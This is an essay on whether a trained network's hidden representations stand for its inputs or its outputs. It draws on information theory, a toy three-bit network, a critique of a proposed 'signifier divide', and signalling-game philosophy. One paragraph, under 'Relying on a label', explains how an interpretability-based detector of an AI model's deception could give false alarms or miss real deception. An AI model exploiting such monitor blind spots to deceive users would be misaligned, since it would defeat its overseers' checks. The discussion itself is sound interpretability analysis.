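# Do a trained network's internal representations stand for its inputs or its outputs?

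## The question and the concepts it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parts. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as the name of an object or a guess at the next word. It works in stages, and its internal state at each stage is a set of numbers. Researchers commonly call these states representations, which implies that they stand for something, but it is less clear what. Because each state depends on the input and affects the output, a researcher can take it to stand for something in the input (there is a curve in this picture), something in the output (the network is about to answer "cat"), both, or nothing in particular.

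Neuroscientists have long used "represent" both for neural activity that corresponds to where an animal is and for activity that corresponds to what it will do next. The standard examples listed in *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) include the place cells of the hippocampus, each of which responds most strongly when an animal is in a particular location, and neurons of the prefrontal cortex whose activity reflects an intention to move the eyes in a particular direction. Neuroscientists apply the word to both kinds of cell because in both they find a systematic relationship between neural activity and the world.

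### Layers, weights and features

A network consists of layers of units, also called neurons. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a_i = f( Σ_j w_ij a_j + b_i )

A common choice for f is the ReLU function, max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting numbers are called the layer's activity. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

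Training sets the weights. Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, list what the researcher has to choose: an architecture (which units connect to which), a loss function that expresses the aim of the task as a number, and a learning rule, nearly always based on backpropagation, that uses the loss to adjust the weights. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the units' activity changes with each new input. So if a unit has a meaning at all, an investigator can't find it from one reading of the unit's activity and has to look at how that activity varies over many inputs.

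Engineers assign meanings in advance only to a network's inputs and outputs. They decide, for example, that a certain input number is the brightness of a certain pixel and that a certain output number is the score for "cat". Beckmann and colleagues point out that nobody makes such a decision for the hidden units, whereas the builder of a Turing machine (the textbook model of a computer) decides what a one or a zero in each cell refers to.

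A feature is a single unit, or a direction in a layer's activity, that an investigator treats as one item with one meaning. A direction is a fixed weighting of the layer's units, and the feature is more active the more the layer's activity points that way. Directions matter because single units often don't correspond to single meanings. *What's in the box*, a long essay on the forum LessWrong by an independent researcher, cites work at the AI company Anthropic showing that networks can represent more features than they have neurons.

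### A network with three input bits

A network small enough to check by hand can illustrate the question. Its input is three bits, a, b and c, each set by an independent fair coin flip, so all eight combinations are equally likely. Layer 1 holds all three bits. Layer 2 holds c and a new unit, d, which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are the same. The output is a copy of d, so c does not affect it. A user reads 1 as "yes" and 0 as "no".

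Ordinary ReLU units can do this if layer 1 has one extra unit. No single ReLU unit can use a and b alone to compute whether they differ, because its weighted sum is too high when a = b = 1. The extra unit, q = max(0, a + b − 1), is 1 only when both bits are 1. Layer 2 can then compute d = max(0, a + b − 2q), which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match. Since a and b determine q, layer 1 still holds no information beyond the three bits.

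Under input semantics, a representation stands for something in the input, so d = 1 means "a and b differ". Under output semantics, it stands for something the network will produce or do, so d = 1 means "the answer will be yes". Both descriptions are true of exactly the same four of the eight inputs.

The two readings are still different claims, as changing the network shows. If an experimenter sets d to 1 while a and b are both 0 (intervening on a feature in this way is called steering), the network answers "yes". On the input reading, d is now wrong, because it stands for a difference between a and b that does not exist. On the output reading, there is no error, because the network does answer "yes". If an engineer instead reverses the last step, so that the output is 1 when d is 0, the input reading stays the same but the output reading is reversed, and setting d to 1 now stands for "no".

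A representation's semantic anchor is whatever determines, if anything does, whether it stands for the network's inputs or its outputs. *What's in the box* proposes that the answer depends on the representation's position in the network, with a "signifier divide" somewhere between the first layers and the last. It grants that one can still describe an early unit, such as a curve detector, by its effect on the output.

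Beckmann and colleagues would accept neither reading. In their view, a trained network shows that a system can solve a task without internal symbols, and the habit of finding symbols in its activity comes from a philosophical picture of the mind. Engineers do reuse a hidden layer's activity for other tasks, but on this view what they get is a representation "for the scientist". It belongs to one particular input, and nobody can recover that input perfectly from it. Nobody can recover a and b from d alone, but the reading "a and b differ" doesn't require that. It names a property that four of the eight inputs share, and d tracks that property without error across all eight. The point that the representation belongs to one input has more force, because the tracking becomes visible only when someone compares the eight cases, and d tracks "the answer will be yes" just as well.

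The word "output" is also ambiguous. It can mean what the network produces or what it ought to produce, which researchers call the label or the target. Training works by comparing the two. The objective function, in Poldrack's description, measures how closely the output matches the goal of the task. If the task is to tell whether a and b differ, the network is always right, so its output always matches the label. If the task is instead to tell whether at least one of a and b is 1, the same network errs whenever both are 1, which is a quarter of the time. We can still tell from unit d what the network will answer, but no longer what the correct answer is. Output semantics in the strict sense concerns the network's own output. When the input determines the correct answer, as it does here, reading d as "the correct answer is yes" makes a claim about the input, even though it sounds like one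 about the output.

### Messages, ensembles and bits

Information theory seems suited to this question because it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, but it does not explain how messages have meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), which began the theory, treats the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. Shannon wrote that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to things or are correlated with them, but he excluded this from the problem: "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." What matters to the engineer is that the message is selected from a set of possible messages, since the system has to work for all of them. Shannon's remark limits the scope of the theory without denying that messages mean things.

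With a set of equally likely messages, the natural measure of information is the logarithm of their number. A relay with two stable positions stores one bit, and N relays have 2^N joint states and store N bits. When the messages are not equally likely, the probabilities come in. MacKay (2003), in *Probability, Entropy, and Inference*, a chapter of his textbook, defines an ensemble as a triple: an outcome x, the set of values that x can take, and the probability of each value. The information content of an outcome is

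h(x) = log₂ 1/P(x)

so that rare outcomes carry more bits. In MacKay's table of letter frequencies, taken from an English computer manual, the letter z carries 10.4 bits and the letter e carries 3.5. Neither number belongs to the letter as such. In a text made up mostly of z's, z would carry very little.

The entropy of an ensemble is the average information content of its outcomes:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x)

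For English letters MacKay gets about 4.1 bits. For the three-bit network the ensemble is the set of eight inputs, each with probability 1/8, and the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows Y. The mutual information of two variables is then the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

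I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning that Y gives as many bits of information about X as X gives about Y. We therefore can't tell from mutual information alone which variable stands for the other.

It also depends on which variables one compares. In the three-bit network, d is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so d carries zero bits about a. It likewise carries zero bits about b alone or about c alone, but it carries one bit about the pair (a, b). An investigator who tested d against the input bits one at a time would wrongly conclude that d is unrelated to the input. MacKay uses the same arithmetic to warn against drawing information as overlapping circles, because two independent bits share no information, yet each determines the other once we know whether they differ.

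One theorem governs what can happen to information on its way through a network. Let X be the input, L a layer and Y the output, and suppose that Y depends on X only through L. The data processing inequality then states that

I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;L) and I(X;Y) ≤ I(L;Y)

Xie's lecture notes for an information theory course at Duke University summarize it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". In the proof, I(X;L|Y) is the information that X and L still share once Y is known. The information that L and Y jointly give about X equals both I(X;L) + I(X;Y|L) and I(X;Y) + I(X;L|Y). I(X;Y|L) is zero, because anyone who knows L learns nothing more about X from Y. So I(X;L) equals I(X;Y) plus I(X;L|Y), which cannot be negative, and the first inequality follows. The second follows because the chain X → L → Y has the same property when read backwards.

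Shannon had already proved a similar theorem for coding devices. The output of a device with finitely many internal states cannot have more entropy per second than the source that drives it, and the two rates are equal if a second device can recover the original symbols from the output.

### What the bits show about the example

Under these definitions, layer 1 of the three-bit network carries all 3 bits of information about the input, because it determines the input exactly. Layer 2 has four equally likely states, each compatible with two inputs. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so layer 2 carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The output has two states, each compatible with four inputs. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the output carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Each layer also carries the full bit of information about the network's own output, d, because knowing the layer's state is enough to work out d.

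| Part of the network | Holds | Bits about the input | Bits about the network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | a, b, c | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | d, c | 2 | 1 |
| Output | d | 1 | 1 |
| Unit c in layer 2 | c | 1 | 0 |
| Unit d in layer 2 | d | 1 | 1 |

The constant column is no accident of the example. In any network without random steps, the input determines the output, and so does every layer. Each of them carries all the information there is about what the network will produce, starting with the raw input. (The count ignores how hard that information is to get out, which is what measures of usable information try to capture.)

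In the version of the task where the correct answer is "yes" if at least one of a and b is 1, the label has an entropy of about 0.81 bits, since "yes" is correct three times in four. Layer 1 carries all of this information. When d = 1, the correct answer is always "yes", but when d = 0, either answer is equally likely to be correct. This leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so d carries only about 0.31 bits. The unit therefore carries all the information about the network's own answer but less than half of the information about the correct one.

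Unit c carries one bit about the input and none about the output, so we should not read it as standing for the output. The numbers do not help with unit d, which carries one bit about each. Finer measures do not help either, because d gives no further information about the input once the output is known, and none about the output once the input is known.

This is because entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on what the outcomes are. The phrases "a and b differ" and "the answer will be yes" describe the same event, which has probability one half, so choosing one description over the other changes none of the quantities. Even swapping the two values of d, so that 1 meant "a and b are the same", would change no entry in the table.

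Poldrack discusses a similar difficulty in the study of the brain. A picture of a landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, but this alone does not show whether the region detects computer screens, scenes or simple edges. Neuroscientists therefore vary the elements of the stimulus separately. They also fit encoding models, statistical models that contain several candidate features at once and estimate how much of the activity each one explains on its own. This method can separate candidates that usually occur together, provided that they sometimes occur separately and that the investigator included the right ones. The two candidates for d always occur together, so a model that contained both would have two identical columns of data, and no statistical procedure could separate their contributions. In a large network the match is rarely so exact, and data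 can show that one description fits a unit better than another. But fit measures correlation, and whether correlation is enough to determine meaning is part of the dispute.

### Language models

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are networks trained to predict text. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer computes a new vector for each position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. It then adds the new vector to the one already at that position. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities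 for the next token.

This design makes the question harder to answer than it was for the three-bit network, for two reasons. First, the input and output share a vocabulary, so a feature associated with the word "Paris" might stand for a "Paris" already in the text or for one the model is about to write. Second, every layer adds to the same running total, so a single vector holds both what remains of the current token and the information used to predict the next one.

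### Relying on a label

Whether a feature's label describes the network's input or its output matters once somebody acts on the label. An auditor might find a feature in a language model that is active on passages in which a character lies, and label it "deception". If the label is true only of the input, the feature will be active when the model summarises a novel about a swindler and may be inactive when the model itself misleads a user. A detector of dishonest behaviour based on this feature would give false alarms and could miss real deception. Unit c is an extreme case, because its label, "the third bit is 1", is correct for all eight inputs, but switching the unit on or off never changes the network's answer.

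Good performance does not show that the labels are correct either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that a network that performs better must also have better internal representations. They compare networks from an open-ended evolutionary search with conventionally trained ones on the task of producing a single image, where they can display everything a hidden neuron does as a picture. The three-bit network can be viewed just as completely, since eight rows list everything d does, and the rows are the same under either reading.

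A label can also be right about what a feature represents but misleading about how the feature affects the output. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes one way this could happen. If a network builds structures out of simpler concepts, the mechanism that combines them might create several distinct "echo" vectors for the same concept, and these could affect the output differently. A vector might then work well for detecting a concept in the model's activity but have little or no effect, or the wrong one, when somebody uses it to steer the model. The paper calls this potential problem a predict/control discrepancy.

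## A proposed dividing line between input and output representations

In *What's in the box*, which was online by May 2024, Joshua Clancy claims that every trained network without loops has a signifier divide (a signifier is a word or other sign that stands for something). Representations before the divide are best described by the input, and those after it by the output. In terms of information theory, Clancy claims that the message travelling through the network starts out based on the input distribution and ends up based on the output distribution.

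The condition about loops matters because in a network with loops a late unit can feed an early one, so "before" and "after" have no clear meaning. The divide need not fall at a single layer. Some networks have connections that skip layers, so a signal can take a short or a long route to the output, and each useful route crosses the divide at its own point. Clancy intends the claim to cover economies and gene networks too, because their parts also change in ways that improve their outputs by some measure.

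### The arguments for a divide

Clancy argues that every representation in a network must get its content from either the input or the output. In this account, to represent something is to model something outside the network, and the network is connected to the outside only through its input, which it uses to sense things, and its output, which it uses to act. The proposal also allows for "helper" units that represent nothing and only make other units' work easier, for example by reducing noise or passing a signal along unchanged.

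Even if the premise is true, it doesn't imply a dividing line. Every layer could contain both kinds of representation, and a single unit could be both. The premise also leaves out the training targets, which shape the weights but are neither inputs nor things the network does. And it leaves out whatever the input reflects but doesn't directly include, such as the hidden state of a game when the network receives only the moves.

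The proposed dividing line is causal simplicity, which means classifying a unit as representing an input or an output by whichever description is causally simpler. Vision networks, for example, have units near the input that respond to curves. An investigator could describe such a unit by its effect on the network's answer, but the description would need many conditions, because later units combine the curve with many other things before the network produces its answer. "There is a curve here" is far shorter. If an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input image, has a unit near its output that makes it draw a curve in a certain place, the output description is simpler. An investigator could list all the input situations in which that unit is active (Clancy imagines 60,000 of them), but "draws a curve here" is far shorter.

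We can try this rule on the three-bit network. Unit a in layer 1 has a short input description, "the first bit is 1", and a longer output description, "the answer is yes if b is 0 and no if b is 1". Unit d passes its value straight to the output, so "the answer is yes" is a simpler description than "a and b differ", which involves comparing two bits. That would put the divide between the two layers. But the extra unit q, which is also in layer 1, has a short description of each kind. It is 1 only when a and b are both 1, and if an experimenter sets it to 1, the network answers "no" whatever a and b are.

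The remaining argument is that networks reuse behaviours. Walking helps in many situations, and a separate routine for each would be wasteful. Training also favours reuse, because connecting a new situation to an existing routine improves performance faster than building another routine. Sidestepping an obstacle is then probably an adjustment within the walking routine. Suppose twenty unrelated situations all activate one unit, which triggers running. Clancy asks whether the unit represents the twenty situations or the behaviour, and answers that a good programmer would name it "run".

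This suggests looking for the divide at units that any one of several unrelated inputs can activate. Clancy calls these triggers, and contrasts them with detectors, which become active only when several inputs occur together. A trigger can have one meaning or several. One vision unit might respond both to cars and to cats' legs, which would not appear in the same part of the same picture. To tell the two cases apart, Clancy suggests looking at the units that come next. The trigger has several meanings if those units treat its activity differently depending on the situation, and one if they always treat it the same way.

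That test counts a unit's meanings but doesn't show whether they concern the input or the output. A unit that responds to pictures of any mammal and a unit that responds to a shape at any of several sizes both have the same kind of wiring as the running unit. Clancy puts both on the input side, so convergence on one unit is not evidence that the unit stands for a behaviour.

The proposal counts a representation as belonging to the output if it is valuable for what it causes, and to the input if it is valuable for what it recognises. But Clancy also argues, earlier in the same essay, that a unit helps the network only if it both picks up something useful about the input and has a useful effect on the output. A mammal unit that had no effect later in the network would be worthless, and so would a running unit that activated at random. Every useful unit could therefore count as both an input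 and an output representation under this criterion.

### Networks with one side, and blurred lines

Clancy makes an exception for networks whose output is a representation of the input. An image classifier, which answers "cat" or "dog", has no real output side, because even its last units recognise things in the picture. A generator that turns random noise into believable images is the opposite extreme. The noise means nothing, so the network has no input side, and all its representations concern the image to come. Other networks fall in between, with the divide closer to whichever of the input or output has fewer dimensions. When the input has many more dimensions than the output, for example, more of the network goes into recognition.

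The exception for classifiers makes the answer depend on what happens outside the network. Suppose somebody connects a cat classifier to the lock of a cat flap, so that the answer "cat" opens it. The output is now a behaviour, and the last units seem to stand for a response, yet no weight or internal state has changed. Similarly, if the three-bit network is treated as a classifier of bit pairs, it has no output side, so d stands for "a and b differ", although under the rule of causal simplicity it stood for the output. Clancy could answer that in a classifier "yes" is only another name for a property of the input, so the two readings are the same. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the network's internal workings do not determine what its units stand for until we decide what its output is.

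The proposal also allows for a blurred line. A toy robot with the rule "if you see something big and moving, run away" has a sharp divide. In a network that catches a ball, the early layers might represent the ball's size, speed and location, and the late layers the position of the hand and fingers. The layers in between may change gradually from one to the other, with no point where they stop representing the ball. Clancy doubts that the divide is ever fully sharp in a network trained by backpropagation.

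There may also be small reversals. A unit that has recognised a face can help other units detect a half-hidden nose. Clancy likens this to a response, because the signal is valuable for its effect on those other units. Near the output, a unit may detect that the network has selected a certain combination of actions and suppress some of them, which is more like recognition. Clancy calls these reversals micro signifier divides and holds that the main divide takes precedence over them. They still weaken the link between position and role, because a unit's depth alone can't rule out that it does work typical of the other side of the main divide.

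No data support this proposal so far. Clancy presents the essay as theory and expects that testing it would require software that nobody has written. Clancy predicts that the number of detectors will drop markedly at the divide, that clusters of triggers will mark the start of the output side, and that any unit beyond those clusters will represent behaviour better than it represents the input. To check the last prediction, a researcher would need a measure of how well a unit represents the input and the behaviour. Clancy considers the divide the deduction most likely to have problems.

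### Testing the proposal with bits

*Can we isolate neurons that recognize features vs those*, a question Clancy posted on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, lists six measures that might separate units that represent features from units with other roles. One is linearity, on the guess that a representing unit's activity is close to a weighted sum of its inputs. The result depends on which inputs one uses. In the three-bit network, d equals a + b − 2q in all eight cases, so it is perfectly linear in the units that feed it, but the best linear fit to the three input bits explains none of its variation. Low entropy is another proposed sign of a representing unit, yet unit c, which copies an input bit, has the highest entropy an on-off unit can have.

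The list also includes mutual information between a unit and either the original input or the output label. In a network without random steps, every unit shares at least as much information with the input as with the label, or with the network's own output if that replaces the label. Comparing the two amounts therefore can't show that a unit belongs to the output side. The input determines every unit in such a network, so a unit's mutual information with the input equals the unit's entropy, which is the most information any variable can share with it.

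A researcher could instead divide each figure by the total available. Unit d carries all of the output's one bit and a third of the input's three bits, which favours the output. For whole layers, though, the output's fraction is always at least as large as the input's, even at the raw input, because every layer determines the output completely. Neither way of counting gives a layer where the representation switches from favouring the input to favouring the output.

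Clancy's own use of information theory concerns how much information representations carry at different points in the network. Each successive representation should carry more information about the input up to the dividing line, and less after it, because many situations can trigger the same behaviour. Going backwards from the output, information about the output should likewise rise up to the dividing line and then fall.

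By the data processing inequality, information about the input cannot increase from one whole layer to the next. In the three-bit network, the counts fall from 3 to 2 to 1. Information about the network's own output stays constant across layers. A connection that skips a layer can give a later layer information that the skipped layer lacked, but the inequality still holds for the combined signals crossing each depth.

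Single units are different. Suppose a new network has two input bits, a and b, each an independent fair coin flip. Its next layer has one unit, w = a + 2b, and its output is max(0, w − 2), which is 1 only when both bits are 1.

| Part of the network | Bits about the input | Bits about the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit a (or unit b) | 1 | 0.31 |
| a and b together | 2 | 0.81 |
| Unit w = a + 2b | 2 | 0.81 |
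| Output, "a and b" | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Unit w has four equally likely values, one for each combination of a and b, so it carries 2 bits. The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415, or about 0.81 bits. If we know only a, the output is certain when a = 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when a = 1. That leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, so a carries 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about the output.

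Measured one unit at a time, information about the input rises from 1 to 2 and then falls to 0.81, as the profile requires. The theorem still holds because w carries no more information than a and b together. Something similar can happen in a language model, where the vector at one position takes in information from earlier positions.

Information about the output goes from 0.81 bits at the output to 0.81 at w and 0.31 at a single input bit, so it falls without first rising. It does rise first if the network has two output units, one copying a and the other copying b. Each output unit then carries 1 bit about the output, w carries 2, and each input bit carries 1.

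So both halves of the profile can occur, but in these networks the peak does not mark a change from input to output. Each network's output only describes its input, so by Clancy's exception neither network has an output side. The count peaks at w because w encodes two bits in one unit.

The typical units of the two sides tend to produce the reverse of the profile, because average information falls through the detectors and begins to rise at the triggers. Clancy points out that in a chain of detectors each is active more rarely than the last, while in a chain of triggers each is active more often. An on-off unit that is on less than half the time has less entropy the more rarely it is on, and so carries less information about the input. Detectors that require one, two, three or four fair bits to be 1 carry 1, 0.81, 0.54 and 0.34 bits. Suppose a trigger turns on when either of two three-bit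 detectors is on, and the two are never on together. The trigger is then on a quarter of the time and carries 0.81 bits, more than either detector.

We get the right profile if we count only what we learn when a unit is on. The averages also include the times when it is off, when we learn little. When the four-bit detector is on, we know all four bits, so that event carries 4 bits of information. By this measure the four detectors give 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, and the trigger gives 2, compared with 3 for each detector that feeds it. Clancy probably meant something close to this in writing that deeper detectors have more useful information about the situation.

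On that reading, however, the profile follows from how often units are active. The mammal unit is on the input side, yet it gives less information when active than a cat unit does, so this kind of fall can happen well before the divide.

The other information-theoretic statement, that the message moves from the input distribution to the output distribution, has a simpler problem. In a network without random steps, the input distribution determines the distribution of every layer's states and of the outputs. There is therefore no layer at which the activity stops depending on the input distribution and starts depending on the output distribution.

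Clancy also says that the network adds information on the output side, much as a chief executive's order gathers detail on its way down a company. This can happen along a single route, because other routes bring in further facts about the input, but the network as a whole can't add information. For example, when a generator turns a hundred random numbers into an image of a million pixels, the image contains no more information than the numbers did.

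### Whether "best described" states a fact

Counting bits does not locate the divide, so the proposal has to rest on the idea that the simpler description of a unit is better. One objection is that simplicity depends on vocabulary. "Run" is short because English has a word for running. If we had a word for "a and b differ", say "mixed", the two descriptions of d would be equally short. An investigator also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, since "curve detector" is short partly because it ignores whatever else activates the unit. Two investigators who made these choices differently could put the divide in different places in the same network, which makes the divide look more like an investigator's preference than a fact about the network.

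A defender can reply that a description's length should include the definitions of any new words it uses. Anyone may coin a word for the 60,000 situations that activate the curve-drawing unit, but its definition is as long as the list of situations. If definitions count, new vocabulary can't do much to change a difference of that size. It can change which description is shorter when the two are nearly equal in length, as they are for d, but the proposal already allows for a blurred region.

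Instead of relying on words, the defender could also count the steps of computation from the input to a unit and from the unit to the output. These counts are facts about the network, but they don't always agree with Clancy's line. A "dog" unit in the last hidden layer of an image classifier is many steps from the pixels and one step from the answer, so the count would assign it to the output, but Clancy gives classifiers no output side.

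The strongest reply draws on the argument about reuse. If networks tend to connect new situations to old behaviours, further training is more likely to add a twenty-first trigger to the running unit than to change what it does. The label "run" would still be accurate, but the list of twenty situations would be out of date. Similarly, a curve detector could acquire new uses later in the network and still respond to curves. On this view, the best description of a unit is the one that stays true as the network learns. Researchers could find out which description that is by labelling units in both ways, training the network further and checking which labels still held.

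Even if such a test succeeded, it would show which label lasts longer, and the other label could still have been true when the researchers wrote it. To conclude that the running unit stands for running and not for the twenty situations, we would also have to assume that a representation means whatever its simplest or most durable description mentions. The arguments for the divide rely on this assumption without justifying it. Which description is more useful also depends on the question. We need to know that the unit means "run" to predict what a robot will do next, but explaining why it ran requires the list of situations, however long it is.

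## Signals between a sender and a receiver, and the frog's fly detector

Clancy's arguments rely on an unexplained assumption about what gives a unit its meaning. Some philosophers have looked for an explanation in systems much simpler than a trained network. They start with signals that mean nothing and work out what has to happen for them to mean something.

### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model, the signalling game, in 1969. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) describes its simplest form. A fair coin flip picks one of two states of the world. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1, and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if not, so neither has a reason to mislead the other.

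If the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver a different act for each signal, each player has two strategies. The payoffs are:

| | Receiver: act 1 on signal 1, act 2 on signal 2 | Receiver: act 2 on signal 1, act 1 on signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: signal 1 in state 1, signal 2 in state 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sender: signal 2 in state 1, signal 1 in state 2 | 0 | 1 |

Lewis called the two successful pairings signalling systems. Swapping the signals in both players' strategies turns one into the other without changing the payoff, so which signal goes with which state is a matter of convention. If the sender sends the same signal in both states, the receiver can only guess, and the average payoff is 0.5.

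Lewis's players choose their strategies rationally, but Skyrms shows that they don't need to reason. In one of Skyrms's learning models, the sender has an urn for each state, with balls of two colours for the two signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the two acts. Each player draws a ball at random and does what it indicates. If the act is right, each player adds another ball of the same colour to the urn they drew from. Skyrms cites a proof that this process converges on a signalling system with probability one.

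Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, treat evolution, learning and rational choice alike, because in all three the consequences of behaviour change the rules that produce it. Training a neural network fits that description. For any hidden unit, the earlier layers act as the sender, the later layers as the receiver, and the unit's activity as the signal. Backpropagation adjusts all the weights to reduce a single loss, so the sender and receiver share one payoff, as they do in Lewis's game.

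### Bits about the state and bits about the act

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville, in *Signals that make a Difference*, give the formula for the information that a signal s carries about the states w:

Σ_w P(w|s) log₂ [ P(w|s) / P(w) ]

We calculate the information about acts by replacing the states with acts. Averaging either quantity over all the signals gives the mutual information between the signals and the states or acts.

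In a signalling system, signal 1 raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of state 2 to 0. The term for state 2 is zero, so the signal carries log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit about the state. The probabilities of the acts change in the same way, so the signal also carries 1 bit about the act.

Suppose now that the receiver does the act that matches the signal only 90% of the time, and the other act the rest of the time. The link between state and signal has not changed, so the signal still carries 1 bit about the state. About the act it carries

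0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

If the sender errs 10% of the time and the receiver always follows the signal, the signal carries 0.53 bits of information about the state and 1 bit about the act.

These numbers don't measure success. If the receiver always does the wrong act, the payoff is zero, yet the signal still carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act. Skyrms thinks it natural to say that the players have not transmitted the information successfully. For Skyrms, the players have transmitted information about the state perfectly if the receiver acts just as he would if he knew the state directly. This explanation doesn't rely on what the sender intends or the receiver understands.

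A signal can carry bits about the act without affecting it. Calcott and colleagues imagine an organism in which the sender turns on two channels at once, one leading to the receiver and the other leading nowhere. Both carry 1 bit about the act, and once we know the state of either channel, the other adds no information. We therefore can't use this measure to tell which channel the receiver uses, although only that channel affects what the organism does. A predator that could observe the idle channel would still learn what the organism was about to do. Similarly, a hidden unit whose outgoing weights were all zero could carry a full bit about the network's answer without influencing it.

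### Reports and commands

In a signalling system, signal 1 goes with both state 1 and act 1, so we could translate it as a report ("it is state 1") or as a command ("do act 1"). Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary explanations of indicatives and imperatives*, concludes that such a signal refers to a state and an act together. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) likewise says the meanings that evolve in Lewis's games seem to be hybrids of assertion and directive, and credits Lewis with noticing this. Unit d in the three-bit network has the same ambiguity, since it goes with both "a and b differ" and "the answer will be yes".

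In Lewis's own test, as Huttegger presents it, a signal is a report if only the receiver has to deliberate, and a command if only the sender does. When both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. Huttegger applies the test to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Monkeys that hear the snake call stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so the call resembles a report. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run up the nearest trees at once, so that call resembles a command. California ground squirrels have one call mainly for birds of prey and another mainly for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the "bird" call for a nearby ground predator and the "ground" call for a distant bird. Huttegger suggests that the "bird" call is better understood as a command for urgent cases, and the "ground" call as a report for less urgent ones.

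These are still interpretations by an observer. To build the distinction into the game, Huttegger lets each player choose whether to deliberate. In state 1, the players earn a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver chooses act 1 without deliberating. In state 2, they earn it only if the sender does not deliberate and the receiver deliberates before choosing act 2. These payoffs make the signal for state 1 a command and the signal for state 2 a report.

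Huttegger counts as deliberation any mechanism that processes information and leads to an output, and treats the distinction as a matter of degree. The test therefore applies to networks. The more computation comes before a unit, and the less after it, the more the unit is like a command rather than a report. This supplies the reason from the theory of signals that Clancy's proposal lacked for linking a unit's role to its position. But it has the same problem with classifiers as counting steps did, because it makes the "dog" unit in the last hidden layer a command.

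Chen (2025) points out in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* that other work on the distinction looks at the information that messages carry instead of the agents' cognitive processes. Kevin Zollman's 2011 paper is an example. The simplest information-based rule would class a signal as a report if it carries more bits about the state than about the act, and as a command if it carries more about the act. By this rule, the signal in the game with the unreliable receiver is a report, and the one in the game with the unreliable sender is a command. But the rule can't find commands in a network without random steps, because no unit there carries more bits about the output than about the input.

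Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, distinguishes directive from descriptive representations by what is wrong when the representation and the world don't match. A shopping list is directive because it tells the shopper what to put in the bag, so if the two differ, the contents of the bag are wrong. If the same piece of paper is used as an inventory of the bag, it is descriptive, and a mismatch means the list is wrong. Millikan proposes that some representations are both at once and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in *Doctor Dolittle* that faces both ways. Unit d and the signals in Lewis's simple game both seem to be of this kind.

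If that is right, d stands for both the input and the output. But that answer may apply too widely. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core principles of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. Classifying every unit of a network the same way would not support a dividing line between its early and late layers.

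Ward (2026) would count far fewer states as directive. In Ward's account, directive representations help explain how a system reaches an outcome under varying conditions, so such a state must contribute to the outcome without being tied to any particular behaviour. Unit d fails this test because it always produces the same answer. The "run" unit in Clancy's robot would also fail if it could only start the legs running. A unit that represented escaping a predator could pass if later units turned its activity into running, climbing or hiding as the situation required.

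### The frog's detector

A theory of meaning should also explain how a signal can be wrong. Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, requires any theory of representation to explain how a neural state can be about a dog when a cat caused it. Much of the debate has concerned frogs. Cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, and their firing makes the frog snap at it. In a pond, the target is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet in a laboratory.

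If the firing stands for whatever it correlates with, it stands for "a fly or a pellet", and the detector is right whether it fires at a fly or at a pellet. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. We can always explain away an error by adding its cause to the list of things the signal stands for. Saying that the firing stands for its cause doesn't help, since a pellet causes the firing just as a fly does. Eliasmith adds that a representation has too many causes. A dog causes someone's "dog" representation, but so do the dog's ancestors and the photons that reach the eye.

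Fred Dretske's 1981 theory is stricter. As Shea and colleagues explain it, a signal has a state of the world as its content only if it raises the probability of that state to one. Firing doesn't guarantee that a fly is present, because pellets can also trigger it. At most, it guarantees that something small, dark and moving is present. The firing therefore has a single content but can't be in error, because a signal that can occur without a given state doesn't have that state as its content.

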